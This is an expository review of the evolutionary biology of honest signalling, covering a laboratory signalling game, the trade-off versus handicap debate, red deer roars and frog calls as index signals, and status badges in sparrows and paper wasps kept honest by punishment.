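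Suppose a second goat is worth 10 to a family that needs only one, and a second apple is worth 1 to a family that needs two. To stop the first family from asking for two goats, "two" must cost at least 10 more than "one". But then nobody would ask for two apples. No set of costs for individual words lets people make all nine requests honestly. The cost has to depend on the whole sentence, and listeners can arrange this by punishing false claims.

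Such punishment also tends to have the shape that keeps the burden of honest signalling low. If a dealer says that a car travels 30 miles on a gallon and it travels 20, the buyer may sue, start a fight or warn other customers. If the dealer says 10, the buyer is unlikely to complain, though the statement is just as false. The penalty rises steeply on one side of the truth and stays flat on the other, as in the toy model. Language also helps people warn others about liars.

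On this account, people should use costly displays when they will meet only once, when nobody can check the claim, or when a liar gains more from the lie than they lose from the punishment. Lachmann and colleagues describe their argument as a sketch. It still needs a model in which words acquire their meanings while listeners enforce honesty, and an explanation of why listeners would punish liars at a cost to themselves.

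### Testing costs in a laboratory game

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports an experiment with 196 students in Budapest that changed the cost of a signal without changing anything else, which is hard to do in animals. In each round, the computer made some players signallers and assigned each a high or low quality that only the signaller could see. A signaller sent one of two symbols to a receiver, who then gave or withheld a resource. A signaller who got the resource won 1,200 Hungarian forints. The receiver won the same amount for giving it to a high-quality signaller or withholding it from a low-quality one. Players changed roles between rounds and played 20 rounds of each treatment. Afterwards, they received their earnings from one randomly chosen round, plus a fixed fee.

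The experimenters combined three prices with three kinds of trade-off, making nine treatments. High-quality players paid 100 forints to send the "strong" symbol, sent it for free, or received 100 forints for sending it. Without a trade-off, both symbols had the same price. With a uniform trade-off, the strong symbol cost every signaller 1,500 forints more than the weak one. With a condition-dependent trade-off, it cost low-quality players 1,500 forints more but high-quality players only 200 more.

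The table gives the share of signals that matched the signaller's quality, the share of responses that followed the signal, and the share of receivers' decisions that were correct. Random choices would score about 50%. The top three rows and the bottom three divide the same decisions in different ways.

| Treatments | Honest signals | Trusting responses | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality players receive 100 | 59.4% | 55.6% | 54.8% |
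| High-quality players pay nothing | 57.0% | 55.3% | 52.7% |
| High-quality players pay 100 | 60.3% | 56.6% | 51.5% |
| No trade-off | 49.1% | 50.4% | 48.2% |
| Uniform trade-off | 55.9% | 51.1% | 51.8% |
| Condition-dependent trade-off | 71.0% | 66.4% | 58.1% |

The price that high-quality players paid had no significant effect on any of the three measures, but the kind of trade-off had a large effect. Receivers did better than chance only when the trade-off was condition-dependent. Honesty was highest when this kind of trade-off was combined with a payment for the strong symbol.

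Even then, signalling was far from perfectly honest. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality players sent the weak symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality players sent the strong one. Low-quality players had an easy decision, because cheating cost 1,500 forints and could win only 1,200. High-quality players had to work out how often receivers rewarded each symbol. Receivers rewarded 80% of strong symbols and 36% of weak ones, so a strong symbol brought in roughly 530 forints more on average and cost only 200 more. Számadó and colleagues suggest that 20 rounds may have been too few for high-quality players to learn that the strong symbol was worth sending. They also note that switching roles may have made players more honest than a fixed role would have.

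The result is strong evidence against the idea that a price alone makes a signal honest, but Grafen's model does not predict that it would. In one treatment where the experimenters expected the handicap principle to predict honesty, the strong symbol cost everyone 1,500 forints more than the weak one, and the prize was only 1,200, so nobody should send it on Grafen's reasoning either.

The "free" and "beneficial" signals also had a cost relative to the alternative signal. In the condition-dependent treatment where high-quality players received 100 forints for the strong symbol, they would have received 300 for the weak one. Honesty therefore cost them 200 forints, as it did in the other two condition-dependent treatments. The experiment did not include the treatment that would have matched the toy model most closely, in which the strong symbol would cost high-quality players no more than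 the weak one but would still be expensive for cheats.

### Trade-offs or costs

Számadó and colleagues use this experiment in their 2025 case for rejecting the handicap principle entirely. They also want biologists to replace the name "costly signalling" with "signalling trade-off theory". A trade-off exists when an animal cannot have more of one thing without having less of another, and they argue that a cost is only one side of it. In Grafen's model, strong males lose less survival for each extra mating than weak males do. If every male faced the same trade-off, all would signal alike.

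A trade-off can be hard to see when animals differ in condition. Strong males may have large ornaments and also live longer. Számadó and colleagues compare them to rich families, which often have bigger houses and better cars. At any given income, a family that spends more on its house still has less to spend on its car.

Trade-offs can also explain deception. An animal that is about to die has little future survival to lose, so it may court more vigorously than its condition justifies. Many studies, though not all, have found this late increase in effort. More generally, signals should become unreliable when good and bad signallers face the same trade-off, however much the signals cost. Számadó and colleagues predict that deceptive signals will be just as costly as honest ones.

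Some critics complain that costly signalling theory has almost entirely ignored dishonesty. This is a fair criticism of Zahavi, but less fair of the modellers who followed him. In 1993, Rufus Johnstone and Grafen argued in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* that signals need to be honest only on average, and that perfect honesty will almost never occur.

Other biologists accept most of the mathematics but see no reason to abandon costly signalling. Chisausky and colleagues follow Penn and Számadó in separating two claims. The handicap principle, which both groups reject, is that all honest signals must be costly wherever interests conflict and faking is possible. The handicap hypothesis is that differences in cost can keep a signal honest while honest signallers bear some cost, and Chisausky and colleagues consider it a valid explanation for some signals. They see costly and nearly cost-free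 signals as two ends of a continuum, and think only field evidence can show where a given species lies on it.

Fraser argues that the toy model is itself a case of costly signalling, since anyone who exaggerates dies. His criterion is that a signal costs a dishonest animal more than an honest one. Jay Biernaskie, Grafen and Jennifer Perry took a similar position in 2014, in a passage that Számadó and colleagues quote. The three described the potential cost of faking as the fundamental aspect of the theory, and included signals that cost honest animals very little. Grafen had made a much stronger claim in 1990, that any signal of quality must be a handicap.

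The two sides now sound very alike. In *why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the new theory, Zachar says the real question is what it would cost someone to fake the signal, "in terms of what else they could have done". Biernaskie and his co-authors, on the other side, could agree with almost all of this.

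Számadó and colleagues argue that the difference is "not merely a semantic quibble". They are right if trade-off theory is compared with Zahavi's original handicap principle, which predicts that costlier signals will be more reliable and that honest signallers will waste resources. Trade-off theory predicts neither, and the laboratory game supports it. But they don't compare its predictions in the same detail with those of the modern version of costly signalling. Trade-off theory and the modern version both predict, for example, that a dying animal will exaggerate because it has less to lose by cheating.

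The one real disagreement is about efficiency. Számadó and colleagues say that trade-offs make honest animals the most efficient signallers, and that the same investment brings a better signaller a larger gain. Chisausky and colleagues give a counterexample in which a hungry chick gains more from food than a fed chick but also finds begging more exhausting. The hungry chick does best with a signal strength of about 5.7 and the fed chick with about 2.6, so parents can tell them apart. Yet the hungry chick gets only about 1.1 units of benefit for each unit of cost, while the fed chick gets about 3.8. The hungry chick begs harder because extra begging keeps adding more benefit than cost up to a higher signal strength, even though its overall return is poor.

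Trade-off theory can cover this case if a "condition-dependent trade-off" means only that the best signal for an animal depends on its state. But the theory then amounts to little more than the claim that signals are informative when different animals do best by sending different signals.

Testing either account requires the experiment that Lachmann and colleagues recommended in 2001, which is to make animals signal more strongly than they should and measure what they lose and gain. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues explain that this is difficult with begging because fed chicks do not beg voluntarily, and drugs that make them beg can interfere with the immune responses that researchers want to measure. In their own experiment, the chicks made to beg longer begged at a higher rate than chicks in 83% of earlier studies, but still within the natural range. If the cost of begging rises sharply only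 beyond that range, the experiment would not have detected the rise.

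## Signals tied to the trait they report

A small stag may be unable to roar like a large one, because the sound depends on the length of its throat. John Maynard Smith and David Harper called this kind of signal an index. In an index, a causal link between the animal's quality and the size of the signal prevents a poor animal from producing a good animal's signal. Begging is not an index, because a fed chick can beg as hard as a hungry one, even if it gains nothing. *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* (2014), by Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, contrasts the index hypothesis with costly signalling theory, in which a poor animal could fake the signal but would lose by doing so.

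The textbook example is that body size limits how deep a sound an animal can make. Much of the evidence for this compares species, and *Male Songbird Indicates Body Size with Low-Pitched Advertising Songs* points out that such comparisons do not test the hypothesis that pitch is an honest signal of size. Elephants make deeper sounds than mice, but pitch is useful to a stag judging a rival only if it tracks size among the stags he competes with.

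### Red deer roars

Mammals produce a call in two steps, as Garcia, Charlton and colleagues (2013) describe in *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency*. First, the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate at a rate that determines the call's pitch. The sound then travels through the vocal tract, the airway above the larynx, which strengthens some frequencies more than others. These resonant frequencies are called formants. In human speech, they distinguish one vowel from another.

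Charlton and Reby (2016), in *The evolution of acoustic size exaggeration in terrestrial mammals*, estimate the spacing of formants by comparing the vocal tract to a straight tube, closed at the larynx and open at the mouth. If c is the speed of sound and L is the length of the tube, it resonates at c/4L, 3c/4L, 5c/4L and so on. The gap between neighbouring formants is therefore

ΔF = c/2L.

If sound travels at 350 metres per second, a 50-centimetre tube has formants 350 Hz apart, and a 75-centimetre tube has formants about 233 Hz apart. This spacing does not depend on pitch, so a stag can have a high-pitched voice and closely spaced formants.

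The vocal tract grows in proportion to the rest of the body, and *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations* ranks formant spacing among the best acoustic predictors of an animal's size, even after allowing for sex and age. Pitch predicts size less well in many mammals because the larynx can grow out of proportion to the body, as it has in howler monkeys.

In *Anatomical constraints generate honesty*, Reby and McComb studied roaring in a free-ranging population of red deer. Young stags had higher voices than adults, but among adults, heavier stags did not have deeper voices. However, the lowest formants that a stag reached during a roar were lower in heavier and older stags. Lower minimum formants also correlated strongly with greater reproductive success.

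Such correlations show that the information is available, but not that other deer use it. To test whether they do, researchers altered the formants of recorded roars and played them to stags. When the formants suggested a larger caller, stags paid more attention and roared back more often. Females on heat also preferred these roars.

Garcia and colleagues then changed the pitch and left the formants alone. To simulate an intruder, they played the same roars to eight harem-holding stags in Richmond Park, London, at four pitches between 70 and 160 Hz, which covers almost the whole natural range. The stags looked towards the loudspeaker in all 32 trials and roared back in 30, but pitch had no significant effect on how often they roared, how long they looked or how long they spent approaching. Eight animals are too few to exclude a small effect, and the time a stag took to look up did vary with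 pitch before the researchers corrected for testing several measures. Even so, stags seem to respond mainly to the formants, which track size.

### How stags stretch the signal

The tube formula also shows that an animal can cheat by lengthening the tube. A roaring stag does this by pulling his larynx down towards his breastbone. According to *Static and dynamic formant scaling conveys body size and aggression*, the larynx usually starts a little below its resting position and reaches its lowest point near the middle of the roar. In the harshest roars, the stag has already pulled it down before he begins. *Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration* reports that male fallow deer lengthen their vocal tracts by 52% on average. By the formula, that reduces their formant spacing by about a third.

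Stags lower their larynxes to sound larger when they roar, but the roar still indicates size because the larynx has to stop at the breastbone and larger stags have longer necks. Suppose two stags have vocal tracts of 50 and 60 centimetres at rest, and both extend them by half, to 75 and 90. Each sounds larger than a stag of his size would with his larynx at rest, but the larger stag still has the lower formants. The first stags to lower their larynxes probably deceived their rivals. Once all stags do it, one that kept his larynx up would only sound smaller than he is.

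Only the fully stretched part of the roar is strictly an index. In the playback experiments with altered formants, stags extended their own vocal tracts further when the caller sounded large, so they can't have been extending them fully in every roar. This is why Reby and McComb measured the lowest formants rather than the average.

Charlton and Reby looked for the same pattern across mammals. Among species with no known adaptation for lowering formants, body mass accounted for 79% of the variation in formant spacing. Species with such an adaptation had lower formants for their size, but mass still accounted for 58% of the variation. Charlton and Reby suggest that these species are no longer held to the original constraint but are limited by another, such as the breastbone. The comparison is between species, so it cannot show that calls are honest within each species, though Reby and McComb's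 measurements show this for red deer.

### Frogs that call lower

In frogs and toads, call pitch tracks body size because it depends on the mass and shape of the larynx. *Territorial male bullfrogs (Rana catesbeiana) do not assess fighting ability* (Bee, 2002) cites several playback experiments in which male frogs were readier to attack or threaten a high-pitched caller. A male that can lower the pitch of his call may therefore avoid attacks or threats.

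Male green frogs do lower the pitch of their calls. In *Size assessment in simulated territorial encounters between male green frogs (Rana clamitans)*, researchers played them synthetic calls of small, medium and large intruders, and the males responded to each with deeper calls. A small male that does this sounds larger, but the disguise is only partial because larger green frogs still tend to have deeper calls. How much it misleads rivals depends on which males do it. If all males lower their calls by the same amount, their ranking by pitch stays the same, as it does in stags. If small males lower theirs more, the calls of small and large males become more alike and pitch becomes a worse guide to size. A deeper call might also be an honest signal of something else, such as readiness to fight.

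Receivers don't always use an available index. In bullfrogs, pitch is strongly related to size, and males can hear the typical differences in pitch between males. Bee played synthetic calls to 82 territorial males in Missouri. Some heard a 95 Hz call, which corresponds to a frog 177 millimetres long, some heard a 125 Hz call, which corresponds to a frog 117 millimetres long, and the rest heard a call matched to their own. The males were about equally aggressive towards all three.

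Bee counted only males that gave an aggressive call in the first round. This could have hidden a deterrent effect, because eight of the twelve males that gave no such call had heard the large frog. But five of those eight responded to the same call on a later date, so Bee concluded that something other than the caller's size had kept them quiet. Bullfrogs may have less need to judge size from a distance, because their wrestling matches seldom cause serious injury. They must still judge it somehow, since fights tend to be between males of similar size.

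### Why the constraint remains

The stag's lowered larynx raises a difficulty for the index hypothesis, because if evolution could move the larynx, it could presumably loosen other links between size and sound. Charlton and Reby give examples of this, including the saiga antelope's trunk-like nose, which lengthens the vocal tract, and the koala's extra set of vocal folds outside the larynx. The breastbone explains why a small stag cannot sound like a large one today, but not why his descendants could not evolve a longer neck or an extra resonating chamber.

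Számadó and colleagues make this objection in general terms, arguing that the index hypothesis rests on a confusion between proximate explanations, which describe how a mechanism works in a living animal, and evolutionary ones, which describe why selection has kept it.

In 2014, Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry added a mechanism of signal growth to a costly signalling model and found that selection can favour index signals because dishonesty reduces fitness. Suppose that a beetle's horn grows in proportion to how well the larva eats, and that a mutation makes the horn grow large on any diet. If underfed beetles with large horns lose more through early death or lost fights than they gain in matings, the mutation will disappear and the link between food and horn size will remain. An underfed beetle then cannot fake a large horn, but only because earlier beetles that could do so left fewer descendants.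 On this view, costly signalling theory explains why the link evolved, and the index hypothesis describes how it works.

Számadó and colleagues themselves take a similar view, that index signals also depend on trade-offs. Charlton and Reby's comparison offers some support. Males had lower formants than their size predicted in species where males outweigh females by more, a difference that suggests stronger selection for large males. Their formants were higher than predicted in species with relatively large testes, where males compete more through sperm after mating. If these correlations are causal, the amount of exaggeration depends on how much it benefits the male, as expected under a trade-off, and not only on fixed anatomy.

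Another reply is that an index can survive the loss of a constraint. Once a mutation for a lower larynx has spread to every stag, formants track size again at a new level, provided that the next limit also depends on size. In an appendix to *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) consider the alternative, a maximum signal that is the same for every male. If males below the top quality can already reach that maximum, the best males have no stronger signal to set themselves apart, and the honest equilibrium breaks down. The breastbone keeps roars honest because it sits lower in a larger stag.

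Even if the fitness lost by cheating explains both kinds of signal in the long run, they differ in whether an animal can exaggerate them within its lifetime. A dying male, for example, can exaggerate his condition by courting harder but not by growing a longer neck.

### From cues to handicaps

The 2018 model concerns how far a signal that starts out as a cue will be exaggerated. Many traits vary with quality before any receiver responds to them. For example, a strong bird may fly best with a longer tail than a weak one does. Once females begin to prefer long tails, males benefit from growing them longer than is best for flight.

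As in Grafen's model, q is a male's quality and p is the females' estimate of it, while a is now the size of his trait. The trait's best size in the absence of signalling is n(q), which rises in a straight line with slope β:

n(q) = a_min + β(q − q_min).

Here q_min is the quality of the worst male and a_min is his best trait size. A male's fitness is

exp(λp) × exp(−½[(a − n(q))/σ]²).

The first factor is his gain from being thought better, and λ measures its strength. The second is his loss from having a trait larger or smaller than his own best size. A small σ means even slight departures from that size are harmful.

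The slope β determines how much fitness a male loses by copying a better male's trait. If λ and σ are both 1 and no male exaggerates yet, a male who copies the trait of a male one unit better multiplies his fitness by about 2.7 through the females' response. If β is 2, his trait is two units too large for him, which multiplies his fitness by 0.14, so he loses overall. If β is 0.5, the trait is only half a unit too large, which multiplies his fitness by 0.88, so his fitness still more than doubles. With a shallow slope, weaker males therefore gain by copying better ones, and the better males have to grow still larger traits to stand out.

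A short calculation gives the size of the exaggeration among males far above the worst. Their traits rise with quality at slope β, so a trait larger by a small amount δ makes a male look better by δ/β, which adds λδ/β to the logarithm of his fitness. If he already exceeds his best size by g, the same enlargement costs him gδ/σ². The two balance when

g = λσ²/β.

The worst male does not exaggerate, because he has no one below him to outdo. Exaggeration grows with quality towards this value. With λ and σ still at 1, the formula gives the following results.

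| Slope β | Exaggeration approached by the best males | Fitness left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% |

Signalling is honest at all three slopes, but at the shallowest, the best males lose most of the fitness they would have had if females had rated them as highly without the exaggeration. Signals range from extravagant handicaps at shallow slopes to barely altered versions of the original cue at steep ones. As σ approaches zero, any departure from the best size becomes ruinous, so exaggeration disappears and honesty does not reduce fitness. A trait that no male can fake is the extreme case of a trait that would reduce fitness too much to be worth faking.

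Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that barn swallows began with a steep slope and peacocks with a shallow one. Experiments published in 2007 provide some evidence about the swallows, suggesting that the tail length best for flight already conveys almost all the information a female needs. The peacock's starting slope is a guess. The model also assumes that females read the trait perfectly. If a trait with a shallow slope is a poor guide to quality at first, females might never begin to use it, and costly handicaps would evolve less often than the model implies.

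Biologists disagree about where index signals belong on this continuum. In 2012, Luke Holman placed them at the end where signals reduce fitness least, because good males don't need extravagant signals if poor males can produce only minimal ones. Biernaskie and colleagues think index signals can occur anywhere on the continuum, since selection should favour a causal link to quality whether the signal reduces fitness a little or a lot. But the 2018 model treats the slope as fixed, so it predicts how far selection will exaggerate a signal that already depends on quality but doesn't explain why that dependence lasts.

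### Telling "cannot fake" from "does not pay to fake"

A correlation between size and signal fits both explanations, so researchers have to test whether a small animal makes itself sound larger when it has more to gain. One way is to record the same male responding to simulated rivals of different sizes. Green frogs lowered their pitch in response to intruders, so their usual pitch was not the lowest they could produce. For stags, the relevant measure is how low each can bring its formants. If they stop falling however threatening the rival, and stop at a higher frequency in smaller stags, anatomy is setting the limit.

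The next step is to make animals signal more strongly than they naturally would, as Lachmann and colleagues recommended. If small males with artificially enlarged signals won more matings and suffered no added harm, only their inability to fake the signal would have been keeping them honest. If they died sooner or got into fights they could not win, faking would not have benefited them even if it had been possible. An honest signal could be both impossible for an animal to fake naturally and harmful to it when artificially enlarged.

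Neither experiment explains why the constraint has lasted. To find out, a researcher could estimate the slope β, the benefit λ and the tolerance σ in several species and check whether steeper slopes go with less exaggeration. The swallow experiments show that researchers can separate the part of a trait that serves flight from the part that serves display. Studying variation in the link itself would give more direct evidence. Some stags may inherit a longer vocal tract than is normal for their size. If they leave fewer young than other stags, selection is maintaining the constraint. If they leave more, the constraint is loosening, and later generations of stags should have lower formants for their weight. If no such inherited variation exists, selection cannot change the constraint, and a small stag's descendants will also be unable to fake a large stag's roar.

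## Cheap signals kept honest by challenge and punishment

Biologists call a patch of colour that advertises fighting ability a badge of status. If a badge takes almost nothing to produce, it is a conventional signal, whose meaning depends on how receivers respond to it. A small stag cannot roar like a large one, but nothing obvious stops a weak sparrow from growing a few more black feathers to match a strong bird's badge. The main thing that might deter it is how other birds would then treat it.

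### Enquist's game

In 1985 the biologist Magnus Enquist showed that free signals can be honest even between rivals. In his game, which Számadó later used for simulations, two animals compete for a resource they cannot share. Each is weak or strong and knows its own strength but not its rival's. Both send one of two signals, A or B, and then each flees, attacks, or attacks conditionally, meaning it waits and fights only if the other stays. A strong animal always beats a weak one, and equally matched animals each win half the time.

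In the honest equilibrium, strong animals show A and weak ones show B. A strong animal attacks a rival that also shows A, but gives a rival that shows B a chance to leave. A weak animal flees from a rival that shows A and attacks one that shows B. Fights therefore happen only between animals of equal strength.

Now suppose one weak animal shows A. Weak rivals flee from it, so it wins resources it would otherwise have had to fight for. But strong rivals take it for an equal and attack without waiting, and it tries to flee too late to avoid injury.

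Let V be the value of the resource, c the average cost of a fight between two weak animals, and L the cost to a weak animal when a strong one attacks it. Let q be the share of animals that are weak. An honest weak animal gets nothing from a meeting with a strong rival and V/2 − c, on average, from a meeting with a weak one. Its expected payoff is

q(V/2 − c).

A weak animal that lies wins V from weak rivals and loses L to strong ones, so it expects

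qV − (1 − q)L.

Honesty is the better policy when

(1 − q)L > q(V/2 + c).

The left side is the harm the liar can expect from strong rivals, and the right side is what it gains by scaring off weak rivals without a fight.

If V = 10, c = 2, L = 12 and half the animals are weak, an honest weak animal expects 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 1.5, while a liar expects 5 − 6 = −1. A liar does better than an honest weak animal if L, the harm from a strong animal's attack, is below 7. At L = 5, for example, the liar expects 2.5. A liar also does better when strong animals are scarce, because it seldom meets one. With L = 12, this happens once more than about 63% of the animals are weak.

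The result depends on whether the liar gets caught. If it could always escape unhurt, it would lose nothing to strong rivals and gain 5 on average, so every weak animal should lie. With these numbers, strong rivals must catch it at least 58% of the time to make lying unprofitable. A threat made from a safe distance should therefore be less trustworthy than one made within the opponent's reach.

Strong animals have no reason to send the wrong signal either, because one that showed B would have to fight weak rivals that would have fled from A.

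Számadó thinks the "soft song" of some birds fits this game. This quiet song takes negligible effort, and it is the only kind of singing in disputes that predicts whether the singer will attack. Song sparrows, swamp sparrows and black-throated blue warblers use it, and retaliation by receivers seems to keep it honest.

How such a system begins is less clear. When Számadó started his simulations with a random mixture of all 36 possible strategies, most populations ended up with no signalling. Honest signalling evolved much more readily from a set of eight strategies, some of which already linked signals to strength. He argues that this second starting point is fair because threats probably develop from informative cues, such as the first movements of an attack. This argument is harder to apply to a patch of black feathers, which has no obvious origin in such a cue.

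### Altered badges in birds

The ornithologist Sievert Rohwer proposed in 1975 that the plumage of wintering birds can act as a badge of status. His main example was Harris's sparrows, which vary in how much black they have on the head and throat. He dyed low-ranking birds to look like dominant ones, and the dominant birds attacked them. In a second experiment, published with Frank Rohwer in 1978, low-ranking birds rose in status when they received testosterone as well as dye. This suggests that a bird needs to behave like a dominant bird as well as look like one, but critics later faulted the methods of the early experiments.

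However, some siskins and red-shouldered widowbirds with artificially enhanced badges gained status without provoking any special challenge. If that were usual in the wild, weak birds should all evolve large badges.

The best-known badge is the black bib of the male house sparrow, which Lachmann and colleagues contrasted with the peacock's train. An early meta-analysis of nine small studies found a medium-to-large correlation between bib size and dominance. Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues repeated the analysis with 13 published studies and six unpublished datasets in *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias* (2018). Where they could get the original records of who beat whom, they recalculated the dominance rankings by a single method.

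The average correlation was about 0.23, on a transformed scale where 0.1 counts as small and 0.31 as medium. The 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.45, so the true average could be zero. Published studies averaged about 0.41 and unpublished ones about −0.09. The published correlations had also shrunk over the years. Not all of the unpublished results were withheld because they were disappointing, since some of the researchers had never tested their data for this relationship. But the typical published test was so small that it had only an 8.5% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and significant results from such weak tests tend to be overestimates.

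The bib might still matter in encounters that these studies missed. Most of the birds lived in small captive groups, where rivals soon get to know one another. *Plumage colouration as a signal of social status*, a review of badges in birds, reports general agreement that badges work best between strangers. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues could not test this. They found only two experiments on the bib as a badge, both inconclusive. A separate meta-analysis across bird species found a positive relationship between plumage and dominance, though it included no unpublished data. Plumage may therefore still work as a badge in other birds, but the house sparrow no longer provides good evidence for this.

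Even a strong correlation between plumage and status would not explain why weak birds don't cheat. Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, cite studies of several species in which dominant birds attacked those with high-status plumage more than those with low-status plumage. They take this as evidence that cheats might suffer extra harm. But a dominant bird might attack any bird that looks like a serious rival, including honest birds with large badges. To show that cheating itself brings extra harm, an experimenter has to change the badge and the bird's behaviour separately.

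### The faces of paper wasps

Researchers have studied this in the paper wasp *Polistes dominula*. In spring, queens start nests alone or in small groups, and in a group the dominant queen lays most of the eggs. The queens' yellow faces vary from unmarked to having several black spots or a wavy black band. These marks contain only about 1% of the pigment in the wasp's body, so they probably take few resources to make.

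Tibbetts and Dale (2004), in *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, studied wasps from Ithaca, New York. Larger females had more "broken" facial patterns (more spots or more irregular edges), and wasps with more broken patterns tended to win staged fights. They then repainted some wasps' faces with model-aeroplane paint. Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* reports that paint that preserved a wasp's natural pattern did not make fights worse. Wasps painted to look stronger than they were suffered more intense aggression when they lost.

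Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, manipulated the appearance and behaviour of wasp queens separately. They painted some queens to resemble the top quarter of the population and gave others a hormone mimic that makes queens more dominant. A third group got both treatments, and a control group got harmless versions of each. Every treated wasp then met an untreated rival of almost the same weight, collected at least five kilometres away to ensure they were strangers. The researchers filmed 81 pairs for two hours each, and an observer who did not know the treatments counted the mounts, bites and grapples.

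Wasps with only a stronger-looking face received significantly more aggression than any other group, and their pairs were more likely to reverse an established ranking. Wasps given only the hormone treatment did not attract extra attacks, but their contests more often ended with neither wasp submitting. Wasps that both looked and acted stronger had none of these problems. A strong-looking face therefore provoked extra attacks only when the wasp's behaviour did not match it.

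This is better evidence for punishment than the early experiments on birds, but each group contained only about 20 pairs, and the study measured aggression over two hours, not survival or offspring. A bluffer that is bitten more often might still do well over a season if her face deters enough other rivals.

Most European studies have not found the signal. Researchers in Spain repeated an American experiment in which wasps had avoided feeding near rivals with broken patterns, but the Spanish wasps showed no avoidance. Green, Leadbeater and colleagues (2013), in *Clypeal patterning in the paper wasp Polistes dominulus*, then followed wild Spanish nests through a season. They used genetic tests to count the female offspring of 252 queens from 38 groups, and also looked at lone queens, rank and survival. Facial patterns predicted none of these outcomes.

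Italian results are nearly as negative. Cervo, Dapporto and colleagues (2008), in *On status badges and quality signals in Polistes dominulus*, found no link between the marks and body size, winter survival, rank or parasites, although larger wasps survived better and ranked higher. Branconi, Baracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the signal value of clypeal black patterning in an Italian population*, offered wasps food guarded by odourless lures with different faces, and the faces made no difference. One other Italian experiment, however, found that queens on their nests were less ready to challenge dead wasps with the highest-quality faces.

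Sheehan and Jernigan (2024) review this evidence in *How does communication evolve?* and conclude that the marks are a signal in North America but perhaps not elsewhere. More than 80% of the wasps in some American populations have black marks, compared with roughly 40% in Italy and 20% in Spain. Temperature may explain part of the difference. Spanish wasps kept cool as pupae developed larger and more broken marks, but unlike in America, these did not track body size.

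Receivers give a conventional signal its meaning, so it could well mean something in one population and nothing in another. The same pattern of results would appear if some of the American findings were false positives. Green and colleagues point out that the link between facial pattern and size differed between American studies, and the link with dominance differed between years. Nearly all the American studies they cite have Tibbetts as an author, so a replication in America by another group would help decide between these explanations.

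### Why receivers trust a signal they could check

If wasps have to test a rival's strength anyway, the badge seems to save them nothing. Dawkins and Guilford proposed an answer in 1991, arguing that theorists had counted the burden signals place on signallers but neglected the burden on receivers of assessing them.

A stag must roar at full effort to hear a rival do the same, and both may end up exhausted. A female sage grouse that prefers males who regularly attend the display ground has to keep attending too. Long or varied displays are demanding to give and take time to judge. When full assessment is demanding and would reveal little new, both sides do better with an easier, less reliable signal.

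Some animals can avoid repeated assessment by remembering individuals. Hens fight when they first meet and then keep to the resulting order. Stags cannot rely on memory like this, because they eat little during the rut and their condition changes quickly. Remembering individuals also doesn't help an animal assess strangers, but it can still learn about categories of rivals. A bird that has lost several fights to birds with dark throats may give way to the next dark-throated stranger without a fight.

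Once receivers stop checking every rival, weak animals can wear the badge and escape detection. Dawkins and Guilford argue that occasional challenges, which they call probing, then limit the cheats. They made the argument in words, but the threshold rule for false alarms also fits this case. Suppose that a receiver gains G by challenging a cheat, loses K by challenging a genuinely strong animal, and gets nothing by giving way. It should challenge when the share of cheats among strong-looking rivals is above

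K/(G + K).

If the food is worth 2 units and a beating does 8 units of harm, a receiver should challenge only if more than 80% of strong-looking rivals are cheats. If the food is worth 8, the threshold falls to 50%. As with false alarms, cheating benefits the cheat only while it is rare, provided that a challenge hurts cheats badly enough.

The value of what is contested matters in real animals too. Rohwer found that birds respected badges more when food was scattered than when it lay in a clump worth defending. Tibbetts and Izzo describe the same pattern in wasps, which rely on a rival's face alone in brief contests over things of little value but test her strength when more is at stake. A badge can therefore prevent many minor fights even if it rarely settles important ones.

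Dawkins and Guilford expect probing to keep cheats at low frequencies, but cheating could become common if receivers challenged only once cheats exceeded 80% of signallers. Cheating stays rare only if some receivers can challenge at little risk. A dominant bird that would lose only 1 unit to a genuine rival should challenge over food worth 8 units once cheats exceed about 11%. This may be why dominant birds are the ones that attack. Where dominant birds are few or occupied with other activities, a much larger share of badges could be false.

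Dawkins and Guilford also predicted that handicaps would be rare because conventional signals would replace them. This argument applies mainly to displays that are slow or risky to judge. As they acknowledge, a receiver can assess the size of a rival's antlers with little time or risk, so it has much less reason to settle for a conventional signal.

### Who pays for the punishment

Challenging a cheat can injure the challenger, so why animals do it needs explaining. Maynard Smith and Harper, in a passage that Fraser quotes, thought this was the real problem, since honesty is easy to explain once punishment exists. A similar problem arises in the study of cooperation. If all animals benefit when cheats are punished, each should leave the fighting to others, and then no animal punishes.

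This difficulty does not arise in Enquist's game, because the attacker is fighting for the resource. Suppose that two strong animals each lose 3 when they fight, and that a strong animal loses 1 when it beats a weak one. If the resource is worth 10, a strong animal gains 5 − 3 = 2 on average by attacking a strong rival and 10 − 1 = 9 by attacking a liar. It attacks because that is its best response to signal A, so it does not need to know that its rival has lied. The liar suffers because it is weak.

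Tibbetts and Izzo explain their wasps' aggression similarly. A receiver that meets a strong-looking but weak-acting rival can win a higher rank by continuing to fight, and the bluffer's injuries are a by-product. Fraser adds that predators also spend energy and take risks when they attack, which is unsurprising because they get a meal. Some punishment may even require no energy or risk. If animals choose other partners after a deception, the liar loses the benefits of cooperation without a fight. Fraser credits this point to the philosopher Kim Sterelny.

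Self-interest explains why receivers challenge a rival they might beat, but not why they would attack a known liar when they have nothing to gain. Searcy and Nowicki wrote in 2005 that they knew of no documented case of animals attacking individuals they recognised as persistent deceivers. The wasp experiment does not provide one, because the rivals were strangers and the receiver could respond only to the mismatch in that encounter. By-product punishment is also limited because a receiver has no reason to expose a lie when the resource is not worth a fight, so small deceptions should often go unpunished.

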